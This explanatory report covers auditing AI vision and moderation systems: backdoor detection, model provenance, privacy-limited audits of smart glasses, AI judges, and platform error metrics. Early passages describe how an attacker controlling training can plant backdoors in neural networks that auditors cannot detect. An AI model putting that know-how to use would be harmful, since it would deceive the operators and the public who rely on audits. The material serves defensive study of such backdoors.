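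These assumptions have survived recent advances in AI-driven mathematics. In November 2026 Anthropic published a new quantum attack on lattices with a special algebraic structure. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, the company found no better attack on unstructured lattices, the kind the theorem relies on.

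The 2022 result for auditors with full access covered only networks much simpler than those in cameras. Choudhary and colleagues extended it to pretrained image classifiers, including modern vision transformers, again assuming that Sparse PCA is hard. They add random noise to the weights and prove that no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from a clean model with the same kind of noise. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes backdoors that an auditor could not detect even with unlimited computing power.

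### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that a skilled attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor, but TrojAI's scanners found most of the backdoors in their tests. A scan can therefore detect backdoors planted by careless or less powerful attackers, though a model that passes may still contain one.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attackers who can only tamper with labels cannot achieve this kind of secrecy. If training can teach a model the rule for recognising triggers from labelled examples, an auditor with as many examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot plant it this way either. Experimental results on four language models were consistent with this. The auditor needs the model and examples with and without the trigger, so the result is most useful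 after an attack has been discovered.

It is sometimes possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) start with a program that adds whole numbers, with results that wrap around like the hours on a clock, and gets a random 15 per cent of sums wrong. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u, has the program calculate x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two results. The answer should still be x + y, but the program almost never receives the original pair. At most about 45 per cent of such attempts go wrong, so the most common answer over many attempts is almost certainly right, even if an attacker has corrupted that particular sum.

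The paper extends the idea to prediction models, with proofs for cases where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple logical rules. Nobody has shown that recognising a phone in a picture is one of these cases, so the guarantee does not yet cover AI vision systems.

A third option is to control the training. The 2022 attack on networks with visible weights requires the supplier to choose the random numbers used in training dishonestly, so Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer supply them and demand proof that the supplier ran the agreed procedure. They warn that such proofs take far more computing than the training itself. The approach also works better when the supplier only provides computing power than when it designs the training method and chooses the data.

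### Provenance controls

No scan can prove that a model has no planted behaviours, so an operator also needs evidence of where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it.

Signed weights are the simplest control. The supplier calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the model file and signs it with a private key, and the operator checks the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that nobody without the key has altered the file since the supplier signed it, but not that the supplier was honest or that the training data were clean. The signature should also cover the code, the preprocessing settings and the threshold, because an attacker who can raise the threshold can suppress detections without a backdoor.

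The choice of signature algorithm needs review. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports, without naming the algorithms, that Anthropic and OpenAI have found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use ECDSA P-256, a common type of signature key, from 15 March 2027. There is no public record of a practical break, and the companies say that the US post-quantum standards are unaffected. CIRG recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations. A supplier could therefore sign each model with two such algorithms, and cameras could reject any file that fails either check.

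Reproducible training lets an auditor repeat the supplier's training run. The supplier hands over the data, the code, the software versions and the random seed, the number from which the computer generates all its random choices. If the auditor's run produces the same weights, the supplier did not alter them afterwards. The auditor should draw the seed after the supplier has fixed the data and code, so that the supplier cannot choose a special one. Exact repetition takes care, because graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time and produce slightly different weights. Repeating the run also takes as much computation as the original training, and if the data were poisoned, it will reproduce the same backdoor.

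Data lineage is a record of where each training image and label came from, who changed it and which pretrained model the developer started with. Checking labels at random is unlikely to reveal poisoning. If 50 images in a million are poisoned, a sample of 3,000 has only a 14 per cent chance of containing one. But if a trigger comes to light later, investigators can use the record to find every training image that contains it, where those images came from and which other models were trained on them. Reese and colleagues think it is impractical for any one organisation to vet all the public data and pretrained models it uses, so operators will depend partly on records that others keep.

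The last control is to check that the deployed model is the one the auditor tested. The auditor records the fingerprint of the tested package. Each camera calculates the fingerprint of its own copy whenever it starts, and does not run if the two differ. Developers often compress a model to fit a roadside device, which changes the file and sometimes the outputs, so the auditor should test the compressed version. Replaying a few recorded images on each camera would reveal an outdated version, but not a copy that behaves differently only when a trigger is present.

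If the cameras also log the fingerprint with every batch of decisions, nobody has to reconstruct later which version was running. Victoria would have had to do that for the 21 months in which its records were incomplete. A compromised camera could still report the approved fingerprint while running something else, so proof of what ran has to come from protected hardware or cryptography.

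## Auditing when people are not allowed to look

An audit needs evidence of what was in the images, but privacy rules often require an operator to destroy that evidence or keep people from seeing it. Victoria's justice department broke its retention rules while checking its road cameras. A longer retention period would have solved that problem, but it would not help where nobody may view the images.

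Smart glasses are a good example, because wearers take them into homes, clinics and changing rooms. The glasses have a camera and microphones in the frame. The wearer asks a question about something in view, the glasses send an image to an AI model, and the model answers. Most errors are wrong answers, which the wearer often can't spot. Someone who can't read Japanese won't notice that a menu translation left out the peanuts.

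### What Meta and Google allow

In February 2026 the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Kenya were viewing recordings from Meta's glasses. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) reports that the workers labelled data for Sama, an outsourcing company, and described footage of people changing clothes and using bathrooms. One worker quoted by Fortune (2026) thought the people in such videos did not know they were recording.

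Plaintiffs in a California lawsuit allege that Meta's privacy marketing concealed this human review, and that some workers saw identifiable faces despite Meta's efforts to anonymise the images. In August they extended the case to bystanders, arguing that bystanders cannot have consented to a practice nobody disclosed to them. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has found them proven. The company told Fortune that it may review data from people who use its assistant, Meta AI, in order to improve its products, and that it filters the data to help remove identifying information. In answers on the website of the retailer Sunglass Hut, Meta also says it does not use photos and videos for AI development if wearers only store them in their phone's gallery.

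In September Meta agreed to stop training AI on visual data from the glasses of wearers who opt out (Bell, 2026, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*). *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a single setting determines whether Meta stores the images, lets people review them and trains its models on them. A wearer therefore cannot allow an accuracy check without also allowing training.

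Google's glasses go on sale on 10 December 2026. *Designing for privacy on intelligent eyewear* (Izadi, 2026) describes the company's protections, which include face redaction, a recording light and encryption. When a wearer asks Google's assistant, Gemini, about a scene, software is meant to redact bystanders' faces before Gemini receives the image. KSL's *Google knows smart glasses have a privacy problem* notes that this redaction does not apply to photos and videos that wearers save for themselves. Google also says it will not use camera images from Gemini questions for training or advertising.

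In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) describes the redaction as a design intention and advises testing it before allowing the glasses near sensitive material. In her summary of the commitments, she does not say whether Google's staff may view redacted images to check Gemini's answers.

The two companies' arrangements leave an auditor with different evidence:

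| Arrangement | What an auditor could measure | What would remain unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Meta, storage on | Error rate on filtered images that wearers shared with Meta AI | Errors hidden by the filtering |
| Meta, storage off | Counts and model scores, if Meta records them | Whether the answers were right |
| Google, questions to Gemini | Counts and model scores, if Google records them | Whether the answers were right, unless someone may view the redacted images |

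Meta's opt-out also makes the reviewed images a biased sample. Suppose wearers who leave storage on ask 70 per cent of all questions, and reviewers find that 4 per cent of the answers are wrong. The other 30 per cent of answers could all be right or all be wrong, so the overall error rate could be anywhere from 2.8 to 32.8 per cent. The overall rate is unlikely to be near the upper limit, but the error rate for people who switch storage off may differ from 4 per cent because they may use their glasses differently, for example to read letters or medicine labels at home.

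### Asking some people for permission

An operator can recruit a panel of wearers who consent to human review. The operator tells them who will view their images and when it will delete them. Reviewers then compare the model's answers with the images. Google's *Limited AR Prototype Testing in Public* describes a similar arrangement for augmented-reality prototypes. A light comes on if the device is going to save images for analysis, and Google deletes them after 30 days. Bystanders can ask the tester to delete images of them.

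The panel's consent does not cover the people around them, so the operator still needs a way to notify bystanders and remove their images. Panel members may also behave differently from other wearers. If they take their glasses off in the bathroom, the audit will contain few questions about what is in the medicine cabinet. The auditor can give more weight to kinds of questions that the panel rarely asks but other wearers often do, but weighting cannot make up for kinds the panel never asks.

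A panel can also be used to test other methods. People can check its images, and software can compute scores and disagreements on the same images. Before relying on those measurements for people outside the panel, the auditor can check whether they rise when the model makes more mistakes.

### What redaction hides

Redacted images protect people only if the software finds everything it should hide. A reviewer will notice a face that the software failed to blur, but seeing it exposes that person. The reviewer usually cannot tell when the software has blurred a useful detail by mistake, because the blur hides what was underneath.

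Blurring a driver's face in a road-camera image may also hide a phone held to the ear. To measure how often this happens, an auditor can photograph volunteers using phones, blur copies of the images and have reviewers label them. If the reviewers recognise 70 per cent of the phones, and later find 30 phones that the AI system missed in a sample of redacted road images, the best estimate of the real number missed in that sample is 30/0.7, or about 43. This estimate is too low if real drivers hold phones to their ears more often than the volunteers did.

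The timing of redaction also affects what a reviewer can check. If the model received the original image, a reviewer with a redacted copy cannot check an answer about someone's expression or name badge. In Google's design, the model receives the redacted image too, so the redaction can cause errors. If a wearer asks about a portrait in a museum and the software blurs the painted face, a reviewer who sees only the blurred version may not realise that a better pipeline could have answered the question.

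### Counts with deliberate noise

Each device can record whether an event happened and report only that, without sending images. But even totals of these reports can identify people. If a company publishes a small group's total before and after one person leaves, the difference reveals that person's record.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on this kind of leak. A procedure that produces statistics satisfies it at level ε if, for any two datasets that differ only in one person's data and any set of results S,

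probability of a result in S from one dataset ≤ e^ε × probability of a result in S from the other.

If ε is 1.1, one person's data can make any result at most about three times as likely. A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise.

Suppose 100,000 pairs of glasses each run two models and record whether the models disagreed that day, and the true number with a disagreement is 2,000. Each device sends its true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4. This satisfies differential privacy with ε = ln 3, or about 1.1, because a true "yes" is three times as likely as a true "no" to produce the answer "yes". On average, the company receives

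2,000 × 3/4 + 98,000 × 1/4 = 26,000 "yes" answers.

It knows how the devices add noise, so it can work backwards:

estimated count = (26,000 − 100,000 × 1/4) / (1/2) = 2,000.

Chance typically moves this estimate up or down by about 270, so the 95 per cent interval is roughly 1,460 to 2,540. The company learns the approximate total but cannot be sure of any one wearer's answer.

The noise is a serious problem when the event is rare. KSL reports that EssilorLuxottica, Meta's partner, sold 7 million pairs of AI glasses in 2025. If all of them used this procedure and 1 in 1,000 had a disagreement, the estimated number of disagreements would be 7,000, plus or minus about 4,500. A trusted server could collect the true answers and add noise only to the total, which would provide the same ε with a typical error of one or two, but the server would hold everyone's answers.

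Repeated reports also weaken the guarantee, because their values of ε add up. After 27 monthly reports, each with an ε of 1.1, the total is about 30, which permits almost any inference about a person. So the operator has to divide a fixed privacy budget among the reports, which makes each one noisier. Even an exact count of disagreements would leave out cases where both models make the same mistake.

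### Monitoring inside two hospital groups

In federated monitoring, each site analyses its own images and sends only summaries to a central team. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) tested this at two large UK National Health Service trusts. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, whose platform they tested. They ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 old X-rays at one site and 564 at the other, to simulate live use. The X-rays stayed on the hospitals' own networks, and a central dashboard displayed the results after an average of 20 seconds.

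The platform monitors the images, the products' outputs and the people who use the products. To check the images, it converts each X-ray into features and measures how far these are from the average, relative to their normal variation. At the first site it flagged 78 of the 898 X-rays, and 90 per cent of those had real quality problems, such as bad positioning or a medical device in the picture. But Luis and colleagues set the threshold slightly above the level that 10 per cent of the images exceeded. A threshold set this way would flag a little under 10 per cent of almost any collection, so the 78 flagged X-rays do not show how common bad images are.

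For the outputs, the platform uses a version of the CUSUM chart that allows for differences between patients. A statistical model uses age and sex to predict the probability, p, that a product will report a certain finding. To detect a doubling of the odds, the chart adds

ln(2/(1 + p)) for each positive result, and ln(1/(1 + p)) for each negative one.

If p is 10 per cent, a positive result adds about 0.60 and a negative one subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to fall while the product behaves as before, and to rise if it starts reporting the finding too often. A second chart is designed to detect a halving of the odds.

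One product produced signals for three findings and the other for one. Luis and colleagues set each chart's chance of a false signal at about 5 per cent and did not correct for running many charts, so some of the signals may be false. At that rate, forty charts would produce two false signals on average. Neither product received an update during the study, and the researchers did not introduce a fault, so the study did not measure how reliably the platform would detect a failing product.

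Four clinicians at each site also reviewed 180 X-rays over three months and accepted or rejected the products' answers. At the first site, agreement started at about 72 per cent and did not increase. At the second, it rose from about 70 to 83 per cent over the ten sessions, according to the fitted model. The clinicians may have started to accept answers too readily, or they may have learned when the products were right. Luis and colleagues could not tell which because they had no ground truth. No individual clinician's results crossed the chart's limits.

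The platform kept raw records for only 30 days, and the second site's other monitoring data expired before the researchers extracted them, so the analyses of images and outputs cover one site. Luis and colleagues recommend keeping the data longer or extracting them automatically. Summaries contain much less private information than X-rays, so an operator can usually justify keeping them longer, though a count of one or two patients may still identify someone.

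### Running an approved program on sealed images

Secure hardware can run an audit without showing the images to the auditor or the operator. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that isolates a program and encrypts its memory, so that even the owner of the computer should not be able to read the data inside. An audit could work as follows:

1. The operator, the auditor and perhaps a privacy regulator inspect the audit program and agree on its cryptographic fingerprint.
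2. Each camera encrypts its images so that only a program with that fingerprint can obtain the key.
3. The hardware calculates the fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key built in by the chip's manufacturer. This is called remote attestation.
4. The cameras check the signature and release the images. The program runs a second model on them, for example, and counts the disagreements.
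5. The program outputs only the agreed totals, with noise if necessary, and deletes the images.

The people who approve the program must check its outputs carefully, because a program allowed to output any text could copy out a private letter. They must also compile the source code themselves and check that the result has the agreed fingerprint.

Google already processes some data in a protected cloud system. *Private AI Compute* (Yagnik, 2025) introduced it as a way to use Google's Gemini models while keeping data private to the user. Pogorelec reports that the glasses do not yet use this system. It protects data while Gemini answers questions, but an audit would need a separate program to check those answers.

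If the hardware is sound, attestation proves that a particular program ran on it. An attacker who extracts the signing key or finds a flaw in the chip can fake the attestation. The auditor should also check the number of images against an independent count, as with a random sample.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A cryptographic proof of inference can establish that a stated model produced a stated output, without relying on secure hardware:

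1. The supplier publishes a commitment to the model's weights. Like a fingerprint, it prevents the supplier from changing the weights later, but it does not reveal them.
2. The camera makes a similar commitment to the image and signs it.
3. The operator runs the model and translates every step of the calculation into equations.
4. Software uses the equations to produce a proof that the committed model gives the output "no offence" for the committed image.
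5. The auditor checks the proof, which is much quicker than repeating the calculation. If it is a zero-knowledge proof, the auditor learns nothing else about the image or the weights.

Producing such a proof takes far more computation than running the model, so an operator could not practically produce one for every image. After the operator has committed to all its answers, the auditor can demand proofs for a random sample. If the operator secretly used a cheaper model for 1 per cent of the images, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of those images, for which the operator could not produce a valid proof.

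Secure hardware can show that the approved model ran, and a cryptographic proof can show that particular weights give a particular output for an image, but neither shows that the output is correct. Suppose a model always misses phones that drivers hold low. When it outputs "no offence" for an image of such a driver, both checks still pass. They would also pass for a model with a planted behaviour. Correctness depends on what was in the car, which is not part of the calculation.

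Proofs are more useful when combined with known test cases. An auditor can measure the model's accuracy on staged images and then demand proof that the same model processed the real ones. This prevents an operator from submitting a good model for testing and using a worse one on the road. The auditor still has to assume that the staged images are as difficult as the real ones.

### AI models as reviewers

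If people may not view the images, an auditor could have another AI model judge them inside secure hardware. But AI judges still make more mistakes than people. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) cites a benchmark for models that judge text and images. The strongest model scored 75 to 80 per cent on it, and people scored over 90 per cent.

They also cite earlier research that found most of these judges' errors were in perception rather than reasoning, so giving a reviewer more time to think may not correct them. When targets are rare, false reports can outnumber real misses even if the rate of false reports is low, as can also happen with human reviewers.

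A reviewer may also base its judgement on the text and make little use of the image. Khanbayov and Kurban examined ways to test for this. They gave AI judges an image and a written chain of reasoning that contained one false claim about it. They then edited the image to make the claim true and left the text unchanged. A judge that uses the image should change its verdict. For a road camera, the text might claim that the driver is holding a phone, and the edit would put one in the driver's hand.

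Their grounding score is

share of verdicts that change after the edit − share that change after a harmless re-encoding of the image.

A judge that ignores images scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A separate detection test uses only the original image and measures how often the judge rates correct reasoning above reasoning with a false visual claim. A judge that ignores the image should succeed at most half the time. Khanbayov and Kurban tested nine judges on four sets of questions, mostly about charts and diagrams. These are the averages for five of them:

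| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision | −0.01 | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 65% |
| VisualPRM-8B | 0.57 | 85% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 87% |

A judge can use an image and still get a low grounding score. On one set of 22 science questions, Llama-3.2-Vision rated the correct reasoning higher every time, but its grounding score was 0. It must have used the original images, so an auditor who relied on the grounding score alone would have rejected it for the wrong reason. Khanbayov and Kurban found six such cases among 36 combinations of judge and question set. They give no margins of error for the individual detection rates, so cases only slightly above 50 per cent are weaker evidence.

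They also derived a formula for how much worse a judge reads the edited image than the original:

fall in reading accuracy = detection rate − grounding score − share of verdicts that change after re-encoding.

For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this is 0.87 − 0.70 − 0.03, or 14 percentage points. On the two larger question sets, the typical judge acted on only about 54 per cent of the changes to features it could otherwise read. The formula assumes, among other things, that the verdict depends on a single visual feature, which is more realistic for a question about the height of a bar in a chart than for one about a crowded street.

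Eight of the nine judges are older models. The newest, Gemini 3.5 Flash, had the highest grounding score, and current models may do better still. But when the eight older judges did a more practical task, choosing among several answers about charts, they picked a visually wrong answer between 11 and 71 per cent of the time, and those with better scores on either test did not reliably make fewer mistakes. An auditor should therefore measure an AI reviewer's errors on the task it will perform.

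Blanking out the image is a poor substitute for these tests. The four commercial judges changed their verdicts 77 per cent of the time when the image was blank, but only 57 per cent when they received an unrelated one.

### Why people still have to check some cases

An AI reviewer can make the same errors as the model it checks, so some cases need ground truth from another source, such as a staged scene or people who checked the images.

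A consenting panel can supply these cases. Suppose an AI reviewer in secure hardware marks 5 per cent of the answers to all wearers as wrong, and 4 per cent of the answers to the panel. People check the panel's images and find that 6 per cent of those answers are wrong. The auditor can add the 2-point difference to the figure for all wearers, which gives 7 per cent. Auditors correct machine labels in a random sample in the same way.

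The correction assumes that the reviewer underestimates errors by the same amount outside the panel. If other wearers ask more often about handwriting, which the reviewer might read badly, the true rate could be higher than 7 per cent. To test the assumption, the glasses could occasionally ask a randomly chosen wearer, just after they have asked a question, whether a person may see the image. Wearers will probably refuse most often when the image is private, so the auditor should publish the share who refused alongside the error rate.

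## What content moderation shows about measuring misses

Social media companies use AI models to find posts that break their rules, and nobody reviews most of the posts the models let through. But staff can open most of those posts, so they can check a random sample, which makers of smart glasses often cannot do. YouTube, Meta and Pinterest all check random samples, and YouTube has published estimates going back to 2017.

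### How platforms sample what got through

YouTube's measure, the violative view rate, is the share of views that went to videos that broke its rules. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines Enforcement FAQs* explains that YouTube samples videos that people have viewed, has reviewers judge each one, and estimates the rate for all views from their decisions. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the rate fell from 0.63–0.72 per cent in the last quarter of 2017 to 0.08–0.09 per cent in the last quarter of 2024. To get an interval as narrow as the 2024 one from a simple random sample, YouTube would have needed to label more than 300,000 views.

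The interval covers only sampling error, and Google acknowledges that reviewers' mistakes could also affect the result. The rate excludes spam, as well as livestreams that have not become ordinary videos. Google hired the statistician Arnold Barnett to review the method. In *YouTube's Violative View Rate Methodology*, Barnett (2021) called it "thoroughly sensible" after studying company documents and summary data and interviewing Google's data scientists. He could have found a flaw in the formula this way, but not videos that reviewers had misjudged.

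Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, calls its measure "prevalence". Unlike the prevalence of targets among a camera's images, Meta's figure is the share of views that show a violation. Facebook (2019) compared it to air-quality testing, in which stations sample the air to estimate the concentration of pollutants. It includes posts that people saw before Meta removed them and posts that Meta never detected. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives these figures for the three categories that changed most:

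| Category | Late 2025 | Spring 2026 | Meta's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% | Language models closed gaps in enforcement |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% | Real-world events |

Both companies measure exposure rates, which differ from a classifier's sensitivity. An exposure rate can fall because the classifier catches more violations, because people post fewer of them, or because the platform recommends them less often. It can also rise during a war even if the classifier catches the same share of violations.

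Pinterest estimates its exposure rates every day. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company is more likely to sample posts with more views and higher risk scores from its safety models, then corrects for the unequal probabilities. For the same number of labels, using the risk score put 6 to 11 times as many violations in the sample. In a simulation with a much less accurate score, the confidence interval was 63 per cent wider, but the estimate stayed within 0.3 per cent of the truth on average.

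At Pinterest, a language model that can also read images labels the posts, and people check a random sample of its labels. False reports are the main danger, as they are when people check road-camera images for rare offences. Pinterest uses the uncorrected rate until false reports make up roughly a tenth of it. If the rate jumps, it labels the same posts again and sends the ones that affect the estimate most to experts before accepting the rise as real.

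### Counting views or counting posts

Google (2021) used two hypothetical videos to explain why it chose to count views. One stayed online for more than 24 hours but had only a hundred views, while the other had thousands of views in the few hours before its removal.

The choice can change the result completely. Suppose a platform has 1,000 videos with a million views between them, and ten of the videos break the rules. Nine of the ten have 10 views each and the last has 20,000:

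| | Share of videos | Share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Before any removals | 1.0% | 2.01% |
| After removing the nine little-watched videos | 0.1% | 2.00% |
| After removing only the popular video | 0.9% | 0.01% |

A platform that counted videos would prefer to remove the nine videos, and one that counted views would prefer to remove the popular one. Counting views makes sense if each view does a similar amount of harm. It works badly for a threat that one person sends to another, which may be viewed only once.

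The result also depends on what counts as a view. *YouTube to change how it counts video views* (Combs, 2026) reported that YouTube planned to change its public view count on 24 August 2026 and had said many creators might see their numbers rise. If a platform used a broader definition of a view in its exposure rate, and the additional views went mainly to harmless videos, the rate would fall even though people saw just as many violations. When YouTube changed how it counted views of short videos in March 2025, it kept the old method for its transparency reports.

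### Removals, "proactive" rates and appeals

Platforms also publish much larger numbers that are a poor measure of misses. Google reports that YouTube removed more than 20.7 million videos in the second half of 2025. As with traffic fines, a rise in removals could mean better detection or more violations.

The proactive rate looks more like a measure of accuracy. The page on hateful conduct in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* defines it as the share of the violating content Meta acted on that it found before anyone reported it. For hate speech it was over 97 per cent in 2021. But the rate leaves out everything that neither Meta nor its users found. Suppose 1,000 posts break the rules:

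| | Classifier finds | Users report the rest of those removed | Nobody finds | Proactive rate | Sensitivity of classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good classifier | 970 | 30 | 0 | 97% | 97% |
| Poor classifier | 97 | 3 | 900 | 97% | 10% |

If users stopped reporting posts, the rate would rise to 100 per cent in both cases. Facebook (2021) acknowledged that its proactive rate "doesn’t tell us what we are missing" and called prevalence its most important metric. Meta still announced in *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had removed over 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92 per cent of them before anyone reported them. These figures don't measure how many scam ads remained.

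Appeals against removals, like drivers' challenges to fines, can reveal wrongful penalties but almost no misses, because nobody appeals when their own rule-breaking post stays online. The European Union requires platforms to count complaints from people who reported a post and disagree with the decision to leave it up. Those complaints can reveal misses, but only among posts that someone reported.

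A low appeal rate doesn't show that removals are accurate either. People may not see the notice, think an appeal is pointless, or have abandoned the account. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them wrongly, and restores 9 of those 90 after appeals. It has reversed 0.9 per cent of its removals, although 9 per cent were wrong.

Meta measures wrongful removals directly by having people rejudge a sample of the content it has acted on. Meta's *Precision* (2025) says that two people may review an item, with a third to settle disagreements. In the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of the sampled actions on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram were correct. This share is the predictive value, which platforms call precision. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* put wrongful removals at about 1 in 10 removals, but fewer than 1 in 1,000 posts. The two figures are compatible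 because Meta removes only a small share of posts.

Meta samples both what it removes and what it leaves up. The two figures it publishes can't be combined to give the classifier's sensitivity, because one counts posts and the other counts views, including views of posts that Meta later removed. To measure sensitivity, an operator should count the same unit in both samples.

### When the ground truth moves

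Whether a post breaks the rules depends on how the rules are written and how reviewers read them. In late 2025, the measured share of Instagram views that showed nudity or sexual activity rose from 0.06–0.07 to 0.09–0.11 per cent. Meta said the rate appeared to rise because changes to its reviewers' training and workflow had affected how they labelled the samples. It gave similar reasons for several increases in the previous quarter. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributed an earlier rise in violent content on Facebook to better training.

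The change in training raised the Instagram figure by roughly half, which is more than the fall of about 30 per cent in nudity on Facebook that Meta later credited to language models. Meta had announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure exposure, beginning with its next reports. Its explanation for the fall may be right, but a change in measurement could have contributed. If the AI systems that enforce the rules and those that measure exposure miss the same posts, the published rate will leave them out too.

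New rules can change the measured rate, just as new training can. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* reports that stricter rules on online gambling slightly raised the violative view rate in 2025. Looser rules can lower a rate without changing what people see. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that Meta rewrote its hate speech rules to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Any of those posts that used to count as violations would no longer count.

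YouTube tries to limit disagreement among moderators before a new rule takes effect. According to its *Singapore Code of Practice for Online Safety Transparency Report* (2025), its most experienced moderators first try to separate examples that break the rule from those that don't. If they are accurate enough, hundreds of other moderators try the same task. This makes decisions more consistent, though moderators can still agree on a wrong answer. At Pinterest, differences in judgement and changes in topics often move the daily rate more than sampling error does, so labelling more posts would not make it much steadier.

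A platform can have reviewers label the same sample under both its old and new instructions to separate a change in labelling from a change in posts. If they find 65 violations in 100,000 views under the old instructions and 100 in the same views under the new ones, the difference comes from the instructions. The platform can then recalculate its earlier figures or start a new series.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

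The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish indicators of their automated moderation's accuracy and possible error rate. The largest platforms, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report these separately for each official EU language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) introduced a common template with fields for accuracy, precision and recall (another name for sensitivity). Platforms must also publish a measure of exposure, such as the share of views that went to illegal or rule-breaking content.

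The largest platforms had to publish their first reports in this format by the end of February 2026. Maynard, in *EU DSA VLOP Dashboard Data*, collected figures from 30 services and noted that these reports include precision and recall. Under the template, platforms report recall "for automatically removed content", but recall also depends on the violations the system failed to remove. A platform has to find or estimate those violations separately, and may choose how as long as it describes its method.

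That freedom makes error rates hard to compare. Suppose 1,000 of a million posts break the rules, and a classifier removes 600 posts, 500 of them correctly. Users and reviewers find 50 more violations, and nobody notices the other 450:

| Published figure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Correct decisions on all posts | 99.94% |
| Precision | 500 of 600 removals | 83% |
| Recall, from a random sample of all posts | 500 of 1,000 violations | 50% |
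| Recall, from known violations only | 500 of 550 violations | 91% |

A platform that reported 91 per cent could therefore have a worse classifier than one that reported 60 per cent. Platforms also differ in their rules, languages and mix of content, and spam is easier to classify than harassment.

Simpler figures have problems too. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) checked the reports of the eight largest social media platforms against 630 million individual moderation decisions in an EU database. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness. YouTube's report listed 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. Earlier research had found that X, Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation, but their database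 entries did not describe the decisions as fully automated. If a platform's records disagree about which decisions were automated, readers can't tell which decisions its error rate covers.

The Act also makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year. They published the first audits in late 2024, and Scott (2025) expected the second round around the end of 2025 (*Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*). KPMG (2026) found that the shopping platform Temu and the pornography site XNXX, which owed their first audit reports in 2025, had not published them by December. Auditors assess whether a platform has met its legal obligations, but the Act sets no maximum miss rate, so a platform could comply while its classifier missed most violations.

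Auditing the figures also has limits. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) includes an outside assessment that its enforcement figures for late 2021 were "fairly stated, in all material respects" under specified criteria. That supports the claim that Meta calculated the figures as it said it did, but even a correctly calculated proactive rate leaves out the posts nobody found.

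### Private photos and encrypted messages

Platforms can measure exposure because their staff can open a sample of posts. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and recipient can read a message, so the company can't sample messages. The search for images of child sexual abuse is the closest parallel to a camera whose images nobody may view. Auditors can't easily test with real images either, because laws in many countries restrict who may possess them.

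Most published moderation figures are counts of flagged content. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta's platforms sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, more than 2 million of them about photos and videos that people had shared. These counts do not show how many such images the platforms missed or how many reports were correct.

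In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would check photos on people's phones before they reached its iCloud storage service. It would have worked in three steps:

1. The phone would calculate a fingerprint of each photo, designed to survive resizing and compression, and compare it with fingerprints of known abuse images.
2. It would upload the result in encrypted form. Apple would not be able to read any results until an account had about 30 matches.
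3. Apple's staff would then look at reduced copies of the matching photos and report the account if they confirmed the abuse.

Apple set the threshold so high because it wanted the chance of wrongly flagging an account to be below one in a trillion per year. If an innocent person's photo library produced 10 false matches on average, and these occurred independently, the chance of 30 or more would be about 1 in 4 million. But similar photos could all match for the same reason, which would make a false alarm more likely.

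The threshold would also have caused misses. If someone stored 40 known abuse images and the system recognised each with a probability of 70 per cent, the account would have only about a 30 per cent chance of reaching the threshold of 30 matches. Apple could not have looked below the threshold to find out how often this happened. New images that were not on the list would not normally match at all.

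Apple argued that outside researchers could inspect the software on the phone and users could check that every phone had the same list of fingerprints. Critics replied that the public could not see which pictures the fingerprints represented, so a government might press Apple to add images of political protest. Within weeks, researchers had extracted the fingerprinting software and produced unrelated images with identical fingerprints. Apple abandoned the plan in December 2022.

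A temporary 2021 EU law allowed companies to scan private messages and required them to report their false positives, but not to estimate their misses. In 2023 the European Commission concluded that the companies' data were insufficient to judge definitively whether the scanning was proportionate.

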